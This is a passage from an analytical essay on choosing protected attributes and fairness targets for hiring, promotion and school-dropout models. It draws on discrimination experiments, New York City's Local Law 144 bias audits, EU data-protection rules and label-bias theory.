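In rural India the gap is reversed. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls, 600 boys finish upper secondary school and 59 girls finish for every 100 boys, or 354 girls. Then 400 boys and 646 girls leave early, so an accurate model would give girls about 62% of the places. A real model might give them fewer, because if it relies on grades and attendance, it could miss a girl with good marks whose family is about to arrange her marriage. Protecting girls is a sensible instruction here because it makes the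 ministry check for this mistake.

If boys leave school early in the cities and girls leave early in the villages, a national model would need to handle both, because a single instruction for the whole country would be wrong for some students. The grading studies don't settle which gender is disadvantaged either, since the bias Lavy found in Israeli secondary schools may not exist among Cambodian or Indian primary teachers.

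A company might train a model on past promotions, or on managers' ratings of potential, to propose candidates for promotion. If the company resembles the retailer that Benson and colleagues studied, it has promoted about 86 women for every 100 men from groups of equal size. A model that imitated those decisions would also tend to propose fewer women, even though the women had better performance ratings.

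"Protect women" is a plausible instruction for this model. Women hold fewer senior posts than men in every region and industry with data, and in the one company where researchers could compare ratings of potential with later results, managers underrated women's potential. Before building the model, the company can make the same comparison in its own records by checking whether women outperform men who had the same rating.

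A company should decide separately for each department whether to give women an advantage. According to the ILO figures in Tilo's article, women are 62.5% of senior managers in human resources but 19.8% of those responsible for profit and loss. Giving women an advantage in both areas might correct an unfair pattern in profit-and-loss roles but create one in human resources.

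## Choosing the protected attributes

"Protect women" is a plausible instruction for a promotion model but a poor one for many dropout models, and it took local evidence to distinguish the two cases. This supports premise 3, that evidence can show which attributes matter. But discrimination surveys take time and money, and developers could more cheaply use whatever attributes their dataset contains or copy the grounds that the law lists. Surveys are worth the time and money only if these two methods lead to worse choices of attributes.

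### Choosing from the dataset

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern counted the protected attributes that fairness researchers had available and those they used. They first listed the grounds of discrimination in six human rights instruments, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and in American lending law and European hiring law. They then looked for these grounds in 36 tabular datasets, which researchers had used in 280 experiments across 142 papers.

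None of the 36 datasets included religion, belief or opinion. Three included disability or health, but no experiment used it as a protected attribute. More datasets included socioeconomic status, but researchers often ignored it.

Simson and colleagues give different reasons why researchers often leave out religion, disability and wealth. Many censuses don't collect data on religion, and the American law that requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' demographics doesn't cover it. Disability takes so many forms that researchers may have put off studying it for fear of oversimplifying. Wealth is often the prediction target, as in the popular task of predicting income from the Adult dataset, and many people think of poverty as deserved. New papers also reuse the datasets and attributes of old ones, which perpetuates these omissions. At two leading conferences on AI ethics, papers mention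 race and gender about ten times as often as religion, disability, socioeconomic status or sexual orientation.

In hiring experiments, Muslim applicants and physically disabled applicants both get more than 20% fewer favourable replies, even after correction for publication bias. Choosing only from the attributes a dataset records would therefore leave out at least two grounds with substantial measured discrimination. The count covers research papers, and a company's own files will lack different attributes. An employer usually knows its staff's age and sex but seldom their religion.

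### Choosing from the legal list

Legislators wrote their lists of protected attributes with discrimination in mind, but the lists differ. All eight sets of rules that Simson and colleagues compared include race and religion, while five include disability, four include age and three include sexual orientation. Five include property or wealth, but European hiring law does not.

A legal list also gives every ground the same rank, and its terms can be vague. "Race", for example, could be divided into two groups or twenty. When a government turns its list into a requirement for AI systems, it may keep only some of the grounds, as New York City did.

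### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's "impact ratio" as its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. This resembles the positive response ratio from correspondence experiments, but real applicants differ in their qualifications, so it measures a gap in outcomes rather than discrimination alone. For tools that only give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If an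 employer interviews only the top 5%, this comparison could miss a large gap in who gets interviewed.

Auditors must report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city took these categories from the form employers already use to report their workforce to the federal government. They do not include age, disability, religion or sexual orientation. An analysis of the public consultation, cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found that industry lobbying contributed to the narrow focus on race and sex.

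The city requires audits for sex but not for age or disability, although hiring experiments find a clear average penalty for older applicants and wheelchair users and none for women. Sex still belongs in an audit of an individual employer, because some large American companies favour men and others favour women, but leaving out age is much harder to justify.

The city's audits also have no separate racial category for people with a Middle Eastern or North African background, although applicants with names from these regions face the largest ethnic penalty in the pooled hiring experiments. Simson and colleagues point out that the US government has classified people from these regions as white. Suppose 800 applicants count as White, of whom 80 have a Middle Eastern or North African background. The tool selects 50% of the other 720 and 31.5% of the 80, a penalty of 37%. The White selection rate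 is then about 48%, and readers of the audit could not detect the penalty. If White applicants are the most selected group, their lower rate also slightly raises every other group's impact ratio.

The city's rule goes further than most fairness research on groups that combine sex and race. The rule includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants, in which women's impact ratio is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. The only combined group below four fifths is Native American women, at 0.79, because the tool selected 7 of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Because this group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave it out of the ratios, but the summary must still give its size and selection rate.

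In the rule's other example, women's ratio of 0.82 would pass the 4/5 rule. But three of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. A check by sex alone could miss a gap like this, though with so few people and 14 groups, a large gap could appear somewhere by chance.

### How the New York law has worked

Gerchick and colleagues searched employers' websites for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. They found audits from about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, though nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this ambiguity.

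In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women. This is roughly what one would expect from the hiring experiments, though differences in qualifications could also have produced the low ratios. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

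The audits have serious gaps. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, this information was missing for most applicants. Auditors may pool data from many employers, so an employer's audit could contain very little of its own data. When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and some used a random number generator to fill in the scores.

Nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law requires, although employers were free to add age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to check for discrimination on more grounds, including age, disability and pregnancy.

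Enforcement was weak at first. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner then in charge told the city council that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not received many complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

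The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers complied. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained a new commissioner and a larger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but those audits still won't cover age or disability unless the city adds them to its list.

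### Using a list or method from elsewhere

A list of protected attributes copied from another country can leave out the most important local ground of discrimination. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They argue that fairness research concentrates on race and gender because these dominate American public debate. At one of the field's main conferences, only one of the 138 papers from 2019 and 2020 examined a non-Western country in any depth.

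Sambasivan and colleagues want researchers to treat caste, religion and gender in India as separate problems that need different fairness methods. The Indian hiring experiments support adding caste and religion to the protected attributes, though the penalty applicants face depends on the occupation.

Recording people's caste is harder than adding caste to a list of protected attributes. Researchers have spent decades studying proxies for Western groups, which are observable features that stand in for group membership. Much less of this work exists for India, and some language software doesn't even recognise non-Western names as names. Surnames signalled caste in the Indian experiments, but only because employers could infer caste from them. A developer can't assume that a surname gives every applicant's caste correctly.

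Sambasivan and colleagues also warn that adapting a model's fairness to India can be "window dressing". When they wrote, half the population had no internet access, so the data mainly described people who were online, typically middle-class men. Protecting caste in a ranking model doesn't help people who never see the job advertisement. A correspondence experiment would also miss them, since it starts with an application. The survey proposal can improve decisions about applicants, but a company needs other evidence to find out who isn't applying.

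Methods can also fail when developers take them from one ground of discrimination and apply them to another. Wang describes a benchmark for language models that began with documented stereotypes, such as the idea that women don't belong in science and technology. Its developers then applied every stereotype to every group, so the benchmark included sentences saying that Asians don't belong in science, which is close to the opposite of the stereotype about them.

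A ranking model could go wrong in a similar way. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender, so removing postcodes might make it harder for a model to infer race without making it harder to infer gender. A company can also calculate an applicant's current age from an old record, but gender can change unpredictably, and how people classify someone's race can depend on the setting. Wang accepts that some methods, such as comparing wages, work for any protected attribute, and only asks developers to justify each use of a method on a new attribute. In the hiring evidence, for instance, men face the penalty in female-typed jobs, so a method built to help women in general would adjust in the wrong direction for those jobs.

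### A selection procedure

These cases suggest using the law and the evidence together, in five steps.

1. List every ground that the law protects in the domain and country where the system will work.
2. Add any other ground for which credible local evidence finds discrimination, such as class in renting or caste in Indian hiring.
3. Define the groups in the way the researchers defined the people who received worse treatment.
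4. Add combined groups where a study has measured worse treatment or outcomes for that combination.
5. Write down why each remaining ground or group was left out, and what evidence would change the decision.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. In the European age experiments, the "older" applicants were generally between 37 and 56. A company that protects only people over 60 would miss most of that group. Similarly, evidence about wheelchair users doesn't show how employers treat applicants with depression.

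Step 4 keeps the number of groups manageable. Two sexes, two age bands, five ethnic groups, three religions and a yes-or-no variable for disability make 120 combinations, so the company's 2,000 applicants would average about 17 per combination. Suppose one combination has 40 applicants, the main comparison group has 900, and the model shortlists 20% of each. The standard error formula for correspondence experiments gives a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.88 for the ratio of the two shortlisting rates. Even with equal rates in its data, the company could not rule out that the model cuts this group's chances by more than 40%.

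Wang deals with the growing number of groups by choosing the combinations that are relevant to the context. In the education data, few of the poorest girls in Angola finish school, which a ministry could overlook if it only compared all girls with all boys and all poor pupils with all rich ones. For hiring, the pooled reviews mostly report one ground at a time, so a company will often find no evidence about a combination. It can still examine combinations that applicants complain about or that look suspicious in its own records, but it should treat an isolated gap in a small group as a reason to collect more data.

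For a company in western Europe that ranks applicants for sales jobs, the record might look like this.

| Ground | Hiring evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Penalty in almost every country tested, largest for Middle Eastern and North African applicants | Protect, with these applicants as a separate group |
| Age | Clear penalty, including for applicants in their forties | Protect, and count people from their late thirties as older |
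| Disability | Consistent penalty for wheelchair users, little evidence on many conditions | Protect, and list the unstudied conditions as unknown |
| Religion | Penalty for Muslims, hard to separate from ethnicity | Protect, and look for a lawful way to measure it |
| Sexual orientation | Penalty of very uncertain size | Protect, and avoid individual records if possible |
| Sex | No average penalty, but employers differ | Check the company's own records before choosing a direction |
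| Class | Modest penalty in a few experiments | Add if a local study confirms it |

If the company had chosen only from its own files, it would probably have picked sex and age. If it had used the legal list, it would have included every row except the last, but would have had no reason to separate Middle Eastern and North African applicants or to set the age boundary below 40. Premise 3 therefore holds in a limited form. The evidence is most useful for defining groups, adding neglected grounds and deciding where to spend effort, but it is a weak basis for removing a ground.

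### When the law and the evidence disagree

The procedure starts with the legal list because the law binds a company whatever a survey finds. Even if a precise local experiment found that employers treat Muslims and Christians equally, discrimination against Muslims would still be illegal, and the company's own model could still discriminate against them.

The law can also restrict what a company does about a well-documented ground of discrimination. Wang notes that American courts examine an algorithm's use of race more strictly than its use of gender. So the ground with the best evidence may be one that the company has little freedom to use as a model input. The company can often still use that attribute to check the model's results, so it should decide on the two uses separately and record both decisions.

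### Grounds that researchers haven't studied

Hiring experiments have rarely included some groups, such as autistic applicants. A company that protected only attributes with published evidence of discrimination would overlook these groups, just as a company that chose only from the attributes in its dataset would overlook groups the dataset doesn't record. Poorly studied groups may also be at particular risk, because the obstacles that keep them out of studies, such as poverty or fear of being identified, can make them easier to mistreat.

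The procedure answers part of this objection by recording "unknown" as a separate result and keeping legally protected grounds on the list. A company should use evidence to leave out a ground only if a study is precise enough to rule out a penalty large enough to matter. If 24% of applications get a favourable reply, an experiment needs roughly 2,700 applications in each group before the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' reply rates fits between 0.90 and 1.10, even when the ratio it finds is exactly 1. Few experiments on a single ground in a single country are that large, so a finding of "no significant difference" will rarely justify leaving out a ground.

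This doesn't help a group that is missing from both the law and the research. Researchers can find these groups cheaply through interviews like those by Sambasivan and colleagues. Such interviews can't show how large the penalty is, but they give researchers a reason to measure it.

### Politics in official surveys

Governments influence which grounds official surveys measure and how they define the groups, so a government that prefers not to find discrimination can stop asking about it. According to Simson and colleagues, whether governments collect data on religion depends on political will. France collects little data on ethnicity, although hiring experiments have found considerable discrimination there.

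Legal lists are open to the same influence, as the lobbying over Local Law 144 shows. Correspondence experiments are harder for a government to control because independent researchers can send applications without needing official records. Developers should therefore not rely on a single official source, and should treat a sudden gap in official data as missing evidence.

The company has interests too, and could choose the surveys whose results it likes. It can reduce this risk by writing down, before it looks at any findings, which grounds of discrimination and which sources it will search, and by having someone outside the development team review the exclusions.

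### Limits on recording sensitive attributes

To compare groups, the company normally needs to know who belongs to them, but processing this information may be unlawful. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as quoted by the Council of European Dentists (2026), prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data about race and ethnicity, political opinions, religious and other beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

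Of the seven main grounds in European directives, the GDPR's special categories of personal data cover ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and, as health data, disability, but not age, gender or nationality. Companies can therefore record age and gender much more easily than most of the grounds with large hiring penalties, which pushes them back towards choosing protected attributes from the data they have.

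The EU's AI Act provides an exception for finding and correcting bias. According to Mondaq, it originally applied only to providers (the developers) of high-risk systems, and only where strictly necessary. The European Commission proposed extending it to providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) of all AI systems, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to keep the strict necessity test and define the scope clearly, the National Law Review reports.

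The amended Act, in force since July 2026, has a new Article 4a. According to DLA Piper, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data for this purpose only to the extent strictly necessary, and only if they cannot achieve the aim effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also describes the article as a legal basis with a condition of strict necessity. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights group EDRi, criticises the amendment for weakening or complicating the safeguards on such data.

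Discrimination surveys could help a company meet the test. If a local experiment finds a large penalty for North African names, the company can cite that as a specific reason for recording ethnic origin. A company that wants to collect every sensitive attribute just in case has a weaker argument. Even with evidence from a local experiment, a company must explain why it can't test the model with fictitious applications instead.

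Collecting data on protected attributes can be dangerous even when it is lawful. In a country that punishes same-sex relationships, a leak could put gay applicants at risk of arrest. Applicants may also suspect that recruiters will see their answers, and those with the most to fear are the least likely to respond. The company can store the answers separately from the applications and keep recruiters from seeing them, but sometimes it is safest not to collect them.

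### Estimating gaps without individual records

When some applicants haven't disclosed their group, the company can calculate the best and worst cases. Gerchick and colleagues did this for the New York audits. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were successful, and another x applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate R lies between two bounds:

s / (n + x) ≤ R ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

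Suppose the model selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be disabled, and another 50 applicants didn't say whether they were disabled. The selection rate for disabled applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 60%. If the model selected 50% of non-disabled applicants, the ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20, which is too wide a range to be much use.

The company does know how many of the 50 it selected, and Gerchick and colleagues suggest using this number to narrow the bounds. If it selected 20, the selection rate for disabled applicants is lowest if, of the 50, only the 30 rejected are disabled (40/130, or 31%), and highest if only the 20 selected are (60/120, or 50%). With the comparison rate held at 50%, the ratio now lies between 0.62 and 1.00, which rules out an advantage for disabled applicants.

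Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed instead that the applicants who didn't answer had the same mix of groups as those who did, the figure fell to 28%. The worst case is unlikely, but the difference shows how much the ratios can depend on the people who didn't answer.

Where nobody has answered, the company can combine its results by area with census figures. Suppose half the applicants come from areas where 70% of people belong to a minority, and the model selects 13% of them. The other half come from areas where 10% do, and the model selects 19%. If m is the minority's selection rate and M the majority's,

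0.7m + 0.3M = 0.13

0.1m + 0.9M = 0.19

The solution is m = 10% and M = 20%, a ratio of 0.5, which the company can calculate without labeling any individual. The estimate assumes that applicants have the same ethnic mix as their area and that each group's selection rate is the same everywhere. If the model gives lower scores to everyone from poor areas, the second assumption fails and the estimate can be badly wrong. New York City bars inferred demographic data from its audits, so an employer there could use such an estimate only for internal checks.

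Another option is to ask applicants whether they belong to the group, but protect them by adding chance to their answers. Each applicant privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads, and answers truthfully on tails, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person belongs to the group. If 53% of 400 shortlisted applicants say yes, the coin accounts for 50 percentage points. The other 3 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 6% of the applicants belong to the group. The company can repeat this for rejected applicants and compare the two shares. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 400 answers, the 6% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the method suits a vendor with tens of thousands of applicants better than a single employer.

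## Choosing the fairness target

Once a company has chosen which groups to compare, it has to decide what should be equal between them. According to Premise 4, evidence about discrimination can guide this choice too. Suppose the company with 2,000 sales applications has records that label 30% of past majority applicants as suitable, but only 21% of past minority applicants. The labels may be wrong because managers marked down suitable minority applicants. Or the labels may be right, but minority applicants have less experience because earlier employers turned them away. The gap may also have arisen without any unfairness, for instance because a job fair for school leavers brought in many inexperienced minority applicants that year.

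| Where the unfairness entered | Are the labels right? | Targets that fit |
|---|---|---|
| In the labels | No | Equal opportunity, or demographic parity if the groups are equally suitable |
| In people's circumstances before the decision | Yes | Demographic parity if the company should offset the disadvantage, otherwise the same as below |
| Nowhere | Yes | Equal opportunity, equalized odds or calibration |

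The company's records would look the same in all three cases, so it needs either other evidence or an assumption.

### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about (the construct space) from what it can record about them (the observed space). For example, a university may care about applicants' grit but have only their answers to a questionnaire about it. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so every fairness method relies on an assumption about it.

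One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely match people's true qualities. A decision-maker who accepts it can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same true qualities, so a large gap in the records must come from how those qualities were measured. Friedler and colleagues prove that under this second assumption, methods that equalize results between groups, such as demographic parity, avoid discrimination. If the groups do differ, these methods discriminate against the group that performs better.

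"We're all equal" can also be a moral claim. On this reading, the groups do differ, but the decision-maker should act as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things the applicants couldn't control, like the local school. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is identical. The distinction matters for the survey proposal, however, because an experiment can provide evidence for or against the factual claim but can't refute the moral one.

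Both assumptions are also false when the groups really differ and the measurement is biased too. This case is common, and Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that it can occur. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses stricter versions of the assumptions, in which the groups are exactly identical or the records exactly right, and these are even less likely to hold.

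*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the model and stresses that the construct space is unknowable by definition. But correspondence experiments partly avoid this problem, because the researchers decide how qualified the fictitious applicants are.

### When managers mislabel suitable applicants

In the simplest model of label bias, a share p of group B is truly suitable, and past managers recorded each suitable member of group B as suitable with probability r. They made no mistakes about unsuitable applicants or about group A. The probability r does not depend on the rest of the application.

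The recorded rate is then p × r. With p = 0.30 and r = 0.70, it is 0.21, so mislabelling alone could produce the gap in the company's records. The same holds for applicants with any particular features x:

P(recorded as suitable | x) = r × P(truly suitable | x)

If a group B applicant has a 60% chance of being suitable, a model that learns from these labels will therefore give them a score of 0.42. If the company accepts scores above 0.50, it rejects this applicant and accepts an identical one from group A. This can happen even if the model is perfectly calibrated on the recorded labels. Dividing group B's scores by r corrects them. The applicant's score becomes 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60, and the group's average score becomes 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30.

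If the company doesn't know r, it can still ask which fairness targets it can check with the biased labels. Suppose a model accepts 80% of the truly suitable applicants in each group and 10% of the unsuitable ones. The counts for 1,000 applicants from group B are as follows.

| Group B applicants | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and recorded as suitable | 210 | 168 |
| Suitable but recorded as unsuitable | 90 | 72 |
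| Unsuitable | 700 | 70 |

The true positive rate on the recorded labels is 168 / 210, or 80%. This is correct because the 210 are a random sample of the 300 suitable applicants, so the model accepts the same share of all 300. The false positive rate on the recorded labels is too high, because the 790 people recorded as unsuitable include 90 suitable ones. The model accepts 142 of the 790, or about 18%, but only 10% of the applicants who are actually unsuitable.

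This kind of label bias therefore distorts a test of equalized odds but not one of equal opportunity. For group A, the company measures a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so the model passes the equal opportunity test but fails the equalized odds test, even though it treats both groups alike. To pass the equalized odds test by changing only group B's results, while still accepting 80% of that group's suitable applicants, the company would have to accept only 7 of the 700 unsuitable ones. It would more likely reject more of group B, including suitable people, or accept more unsuitable members of group A.

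In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove more generally that when a firm trains on labels with this error, decision rules that satisfy demographic parity or equal true positive rates on the biased data also satisfy them on the true data. The same isn't true of equal false positive rates or equalized odds. Demographic parity still holds on the true data simply because it doesn't use the labels.

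The conclusion depends on the direction of the error. Suppose instead that managers judged group B correctly but recorded 10% of group A's unsuitable applicants as suitable, perhaps as favours to friends. Group A's false positive rate would still be measured correctly, because the applicants recorded as unsuitable would be a random sample of all the unsuitable ones. Its true positive rate would appear to be about 67% instead of 80%, so equal opportunity would now be the misleading test. Researchers running correspondence experiments mostly send applications good enough for the job, so the results can show that employers overlook suitable minority applicants but provide little evidence about leniency towards unsuitable majority ones.

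In practice, even mild label bias matters. The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. This harmed equal opportunity considerably more than removing members of the group from the data did, and flipping a fifth of the labels was enough for a sizable effect. (These models had no fairness constraint, so the result is consistent with the derivation.)

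A company that measures fairness on biased labels may also think its model is getting fairer when it isn't. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) raised label bias from 50% to 75% in an experiment on face images. The measured accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

### When the groups also differ in suitability

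So far, both groups have had 300 suitable applicants per 1,000, and the model accepts 310 from each, so it also satisfies demographic parity. Now suppose that only 200 of group B's 1,000 applicants are suitable, and that managers again recorded 70% of them as suitable. The recorded suitability rate is 14% for group B and 30% for group A. Label bias explains 6 points of this 16-point gap, and a real difference in suitability explains the other 10.

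Demographic parity would close the entire 16-point gap. If the company could identify suitable applicants perfectly, it would accept 300 from group A and 200 from group B. Demographic parity would fill the same 500 places with 250 from each group, so 50 suitable people from group A would lose their places to 50 unsuitable people from group B. Equal opportunity doesn't overcorrect in this way, because the true positive rate measured on the recorded labels is correct for any value of p.

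Some targets conflict less than the theorems about exact equality suggest. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. If a company tolerates small differences, many models can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision (the share of accepted people who are suitable), even when base rates differ moderately. With base rates of 30% and 20%, for example, a model can have 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups. Its false positive rates are then 8.6% and 5.0%, a difference that many companies would accept. But the model still accepts 30% of one group and 20% of the other, so a company with a small tolerance must still choose between demographic parity and the other targets.

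### How much equal opportunity can repair

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, requiring equal opportunity leads an algorithm trained on biased labels to the rule it would have learned from correct ones.

Suppose 70% of the applicants with the best CVs are suitable. With r = 0.70, the records count only 49% of those in group B as suitable. An algorithm that only minimises errors on the recorded labels will reject all the group B applicants with the best CVs, because 51% of them are labelled unsuitable. If the algorithm must also have equal true positive rates, it can reject everyone in group B only by rejecting everyone in group A too. The labels in group A are correct, and rejecting everyone there would cause many errors, so the algorithm makes fewer errors overall by accepting the best applicants from both groups.

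The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate η in each, which also makes the base rates equal.
2. These errors fall at random.
3. Managers mislabel group B's suitable applicants at random, as in the derivation above.
4. Group B is not too large and the outcome not too unpredictable. If b is group B's share of all applicants and label bias is the only problem, this condition reduces to

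1 − 2η > 2b(1 − r)(1 − η)

With r = 0.70 and groups of equal size, the inequality holds as long as the best rule is wrong about fewer than 41% of people. If the inequality fails, the algorithm does best by rejecting everybody. The theorem also assumes that data is unlimited, and that either the rule is allowed to use group membership or the data is rich enough to reveal it.

Blum and Stangl extend the result to data that is missing some of group B's applicants, and they conclude that demographic parity doesn't work. In their example, half of group B's suitable applicants never enter the data. The correct rule then accepts a third of the group B applicants in the data and half of group A's, which breaks demographic parity. This objection doesn't apply when the labels are the only problem. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give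 exact conditions for both targets. When nobody is missing, the two sets of conditions reduce to the same inequality. This is expected, because the base rates are then equal, and demographic parity overcorrects only when they differ.

Sharma and Deshpande also show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and they relax some of the assumptions by letting the error rate vary between applicants, up to a limit. The result also extends to any distribution of data if the model can refer uncertain cases to a human and the best rule with this option already satisfies equal opportunity on the remaining cases. But if each round of decisions produces the data for the next, and some of group B's unsuitable applicants also disappear from the data each time, then after enough rounds equal opportunity can no longer recover the right rule.

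Simulations are less encouraging than the theorem. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) added known biases to artificial data and compared the resulting models with the unbiased truth. They tested equalized odds, which Blum and Stangl had also shown to work when suitable people are missing from the data and the labels are correct. The method needed a considerable amount of data, and with smaller datasets and mild to moderate bias it did no better than ordinary training. It can't recover the best rule if base rates differ between groups, because that rule doesn't satisfy equalized odds. So a company with 2,000 applications can't count on a fairness constraint to correct its managers' mistakes.

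Blum and Stangl's other remedy gives extra weight to group B's positive labels. With p = 0.30 and r = 0.70, each one would count about 1.6 times. They find the weight by comparing the two groups' recorded rates, which works only if the true rates are equal. An outside estimate of r would make that assumption unnecessary, which is the best technical argument for using discrimination surveys to choose a target.

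### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Managers probably don't overlook people at random. They may accept minority applicants with local degrees and overlook those with foreign ones. A model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same, and we can't detect the mistake from the recorded labels.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a way to calculate how much this could matter. It finds the best and worst cases for a given number of mistakes, without assuming that the mistakes are random. In the table above, the model accepts 168 of the 210 group B applicants recorded as suitable, a measured true positive rate of 80%. If it rejects all 90 suitable applicants whom managers overlooked, the actual rate is 168 / 300, or 56%. If it accepts them all, the rate is 258 / 300, or 86%. The actual rate could be anywhere in this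 range, and is likely to be nearer the lower end if managers overlooked a recognisable type of applicant.

Fogliato and colleagues developed the method for tools that predict reoffending. The data record arrests, so people who reoffend without being caught count as law-abiding. The researchers assumed that this happened more often with white defendants and asked how many such cases would overturn earlier findings about COMPAS, a tool used by American courts. COMPAS looked well calibrated by race, but it could fail the calibration test if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught. At 7%, it might fail no matter how those defendants' scores were distributed. In one version of the test, 20 such defendants with the same score were enough to make it fail.

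The method can also make a tool look fairer. A tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data was clearly miscalibrated by race when reoffending was measured by arrests. But it could have been calibrated if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. Those 1,001 would be about 7% of all white reoffenders. The method is useful because it calculates how biased the labels would have to be to change the conclusion, and a survey may be able to show whether that much bias is plausible.

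### Using a response ratio to estimate label bias

A positive response ratio of 0.70 seems usable directly as r. If equally qualified minority applicants get 70% as many favourable replies, perhaps managers recognised 70% as many of the suitable ones. The ratio is relative, because employers also overlook suitable majority applicants, but a relative value is enough to compare the groups. If managers recognised 90% of suitable majority applicants and 63% of suitable minority applicants, dividing the minority's rate by 0.70 makes the two groups comparable.

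Correspondence experiments match the label best when it records whom the company invited to interview, because they measure much the same decision. If the label records who got the job, a ratio for first replies leaves out discrimination at the interview. If the label is a sales figure, the ratio has no clear connection with it. No correspondence experiment exists for promotions, but label bias can arise there too, for example when managers underrate women's potential, as they did at the retailer.

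A national ratio is also an average over employers, and discrimination is concentrated in some of them. This company's managers may have treated everyone equally, in which case dividing by 0.70 would give minority applicants an unfair advantage. The ratio may also vary with qualifications. Suppose managers recorded as suitable 90% of the suitable minority applicants with strong CVs and 50% of those with weaker ones, and the two groups are the same size. The average is still 0.70, but dividing every score by 0.70 raises the strong applicants' scores too much and the weaker applicants' scores too little. This variation also distorts the true positive rate, which is used to test for equal opportunity. If a model accepts 95% of the suitable applicants with strong CVs and 65% of those with weaker ones, its true positive rate is 80%, but calculating it from the managers' records gives 84%.

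Using a range of values for r is the best reply to these objections. The experiment with 1,000 applications per group gave a ratio of 0.70, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.84. The table applies this range to three possible recorded rates for the minority, assuming a recorded rate of 30% for the majority.

| Minority's recorded rate | Corrected, r = 0.59 | Corrected, r = 0.70 | Corrected, r = 0.84 | Value of r at which the groups are equal |
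|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 24% | 20% | 17% | 0.47 |
| 21% | 36% | 30% | 25% | 0.70 |
| 27% | 46% | 39% | 32% | 0.90 |

Which group is more suitable on average depends on whether r is above or below the minority's recorded rate divided by the majority's. If the minority's recorded rate is 14%, this ratio is 0.47, which is below the whole range for r. The minority is then less suitable on average even after the correction, and demographic parity would overcorrect. If the recorded rate is 27%, the ratio is above the range, so the minority is more suitable on average and demographic parity would still hold it back. If the recorded rate is 21%, the ratio is within the range, and the evidence doesn't show which group is more suitable.

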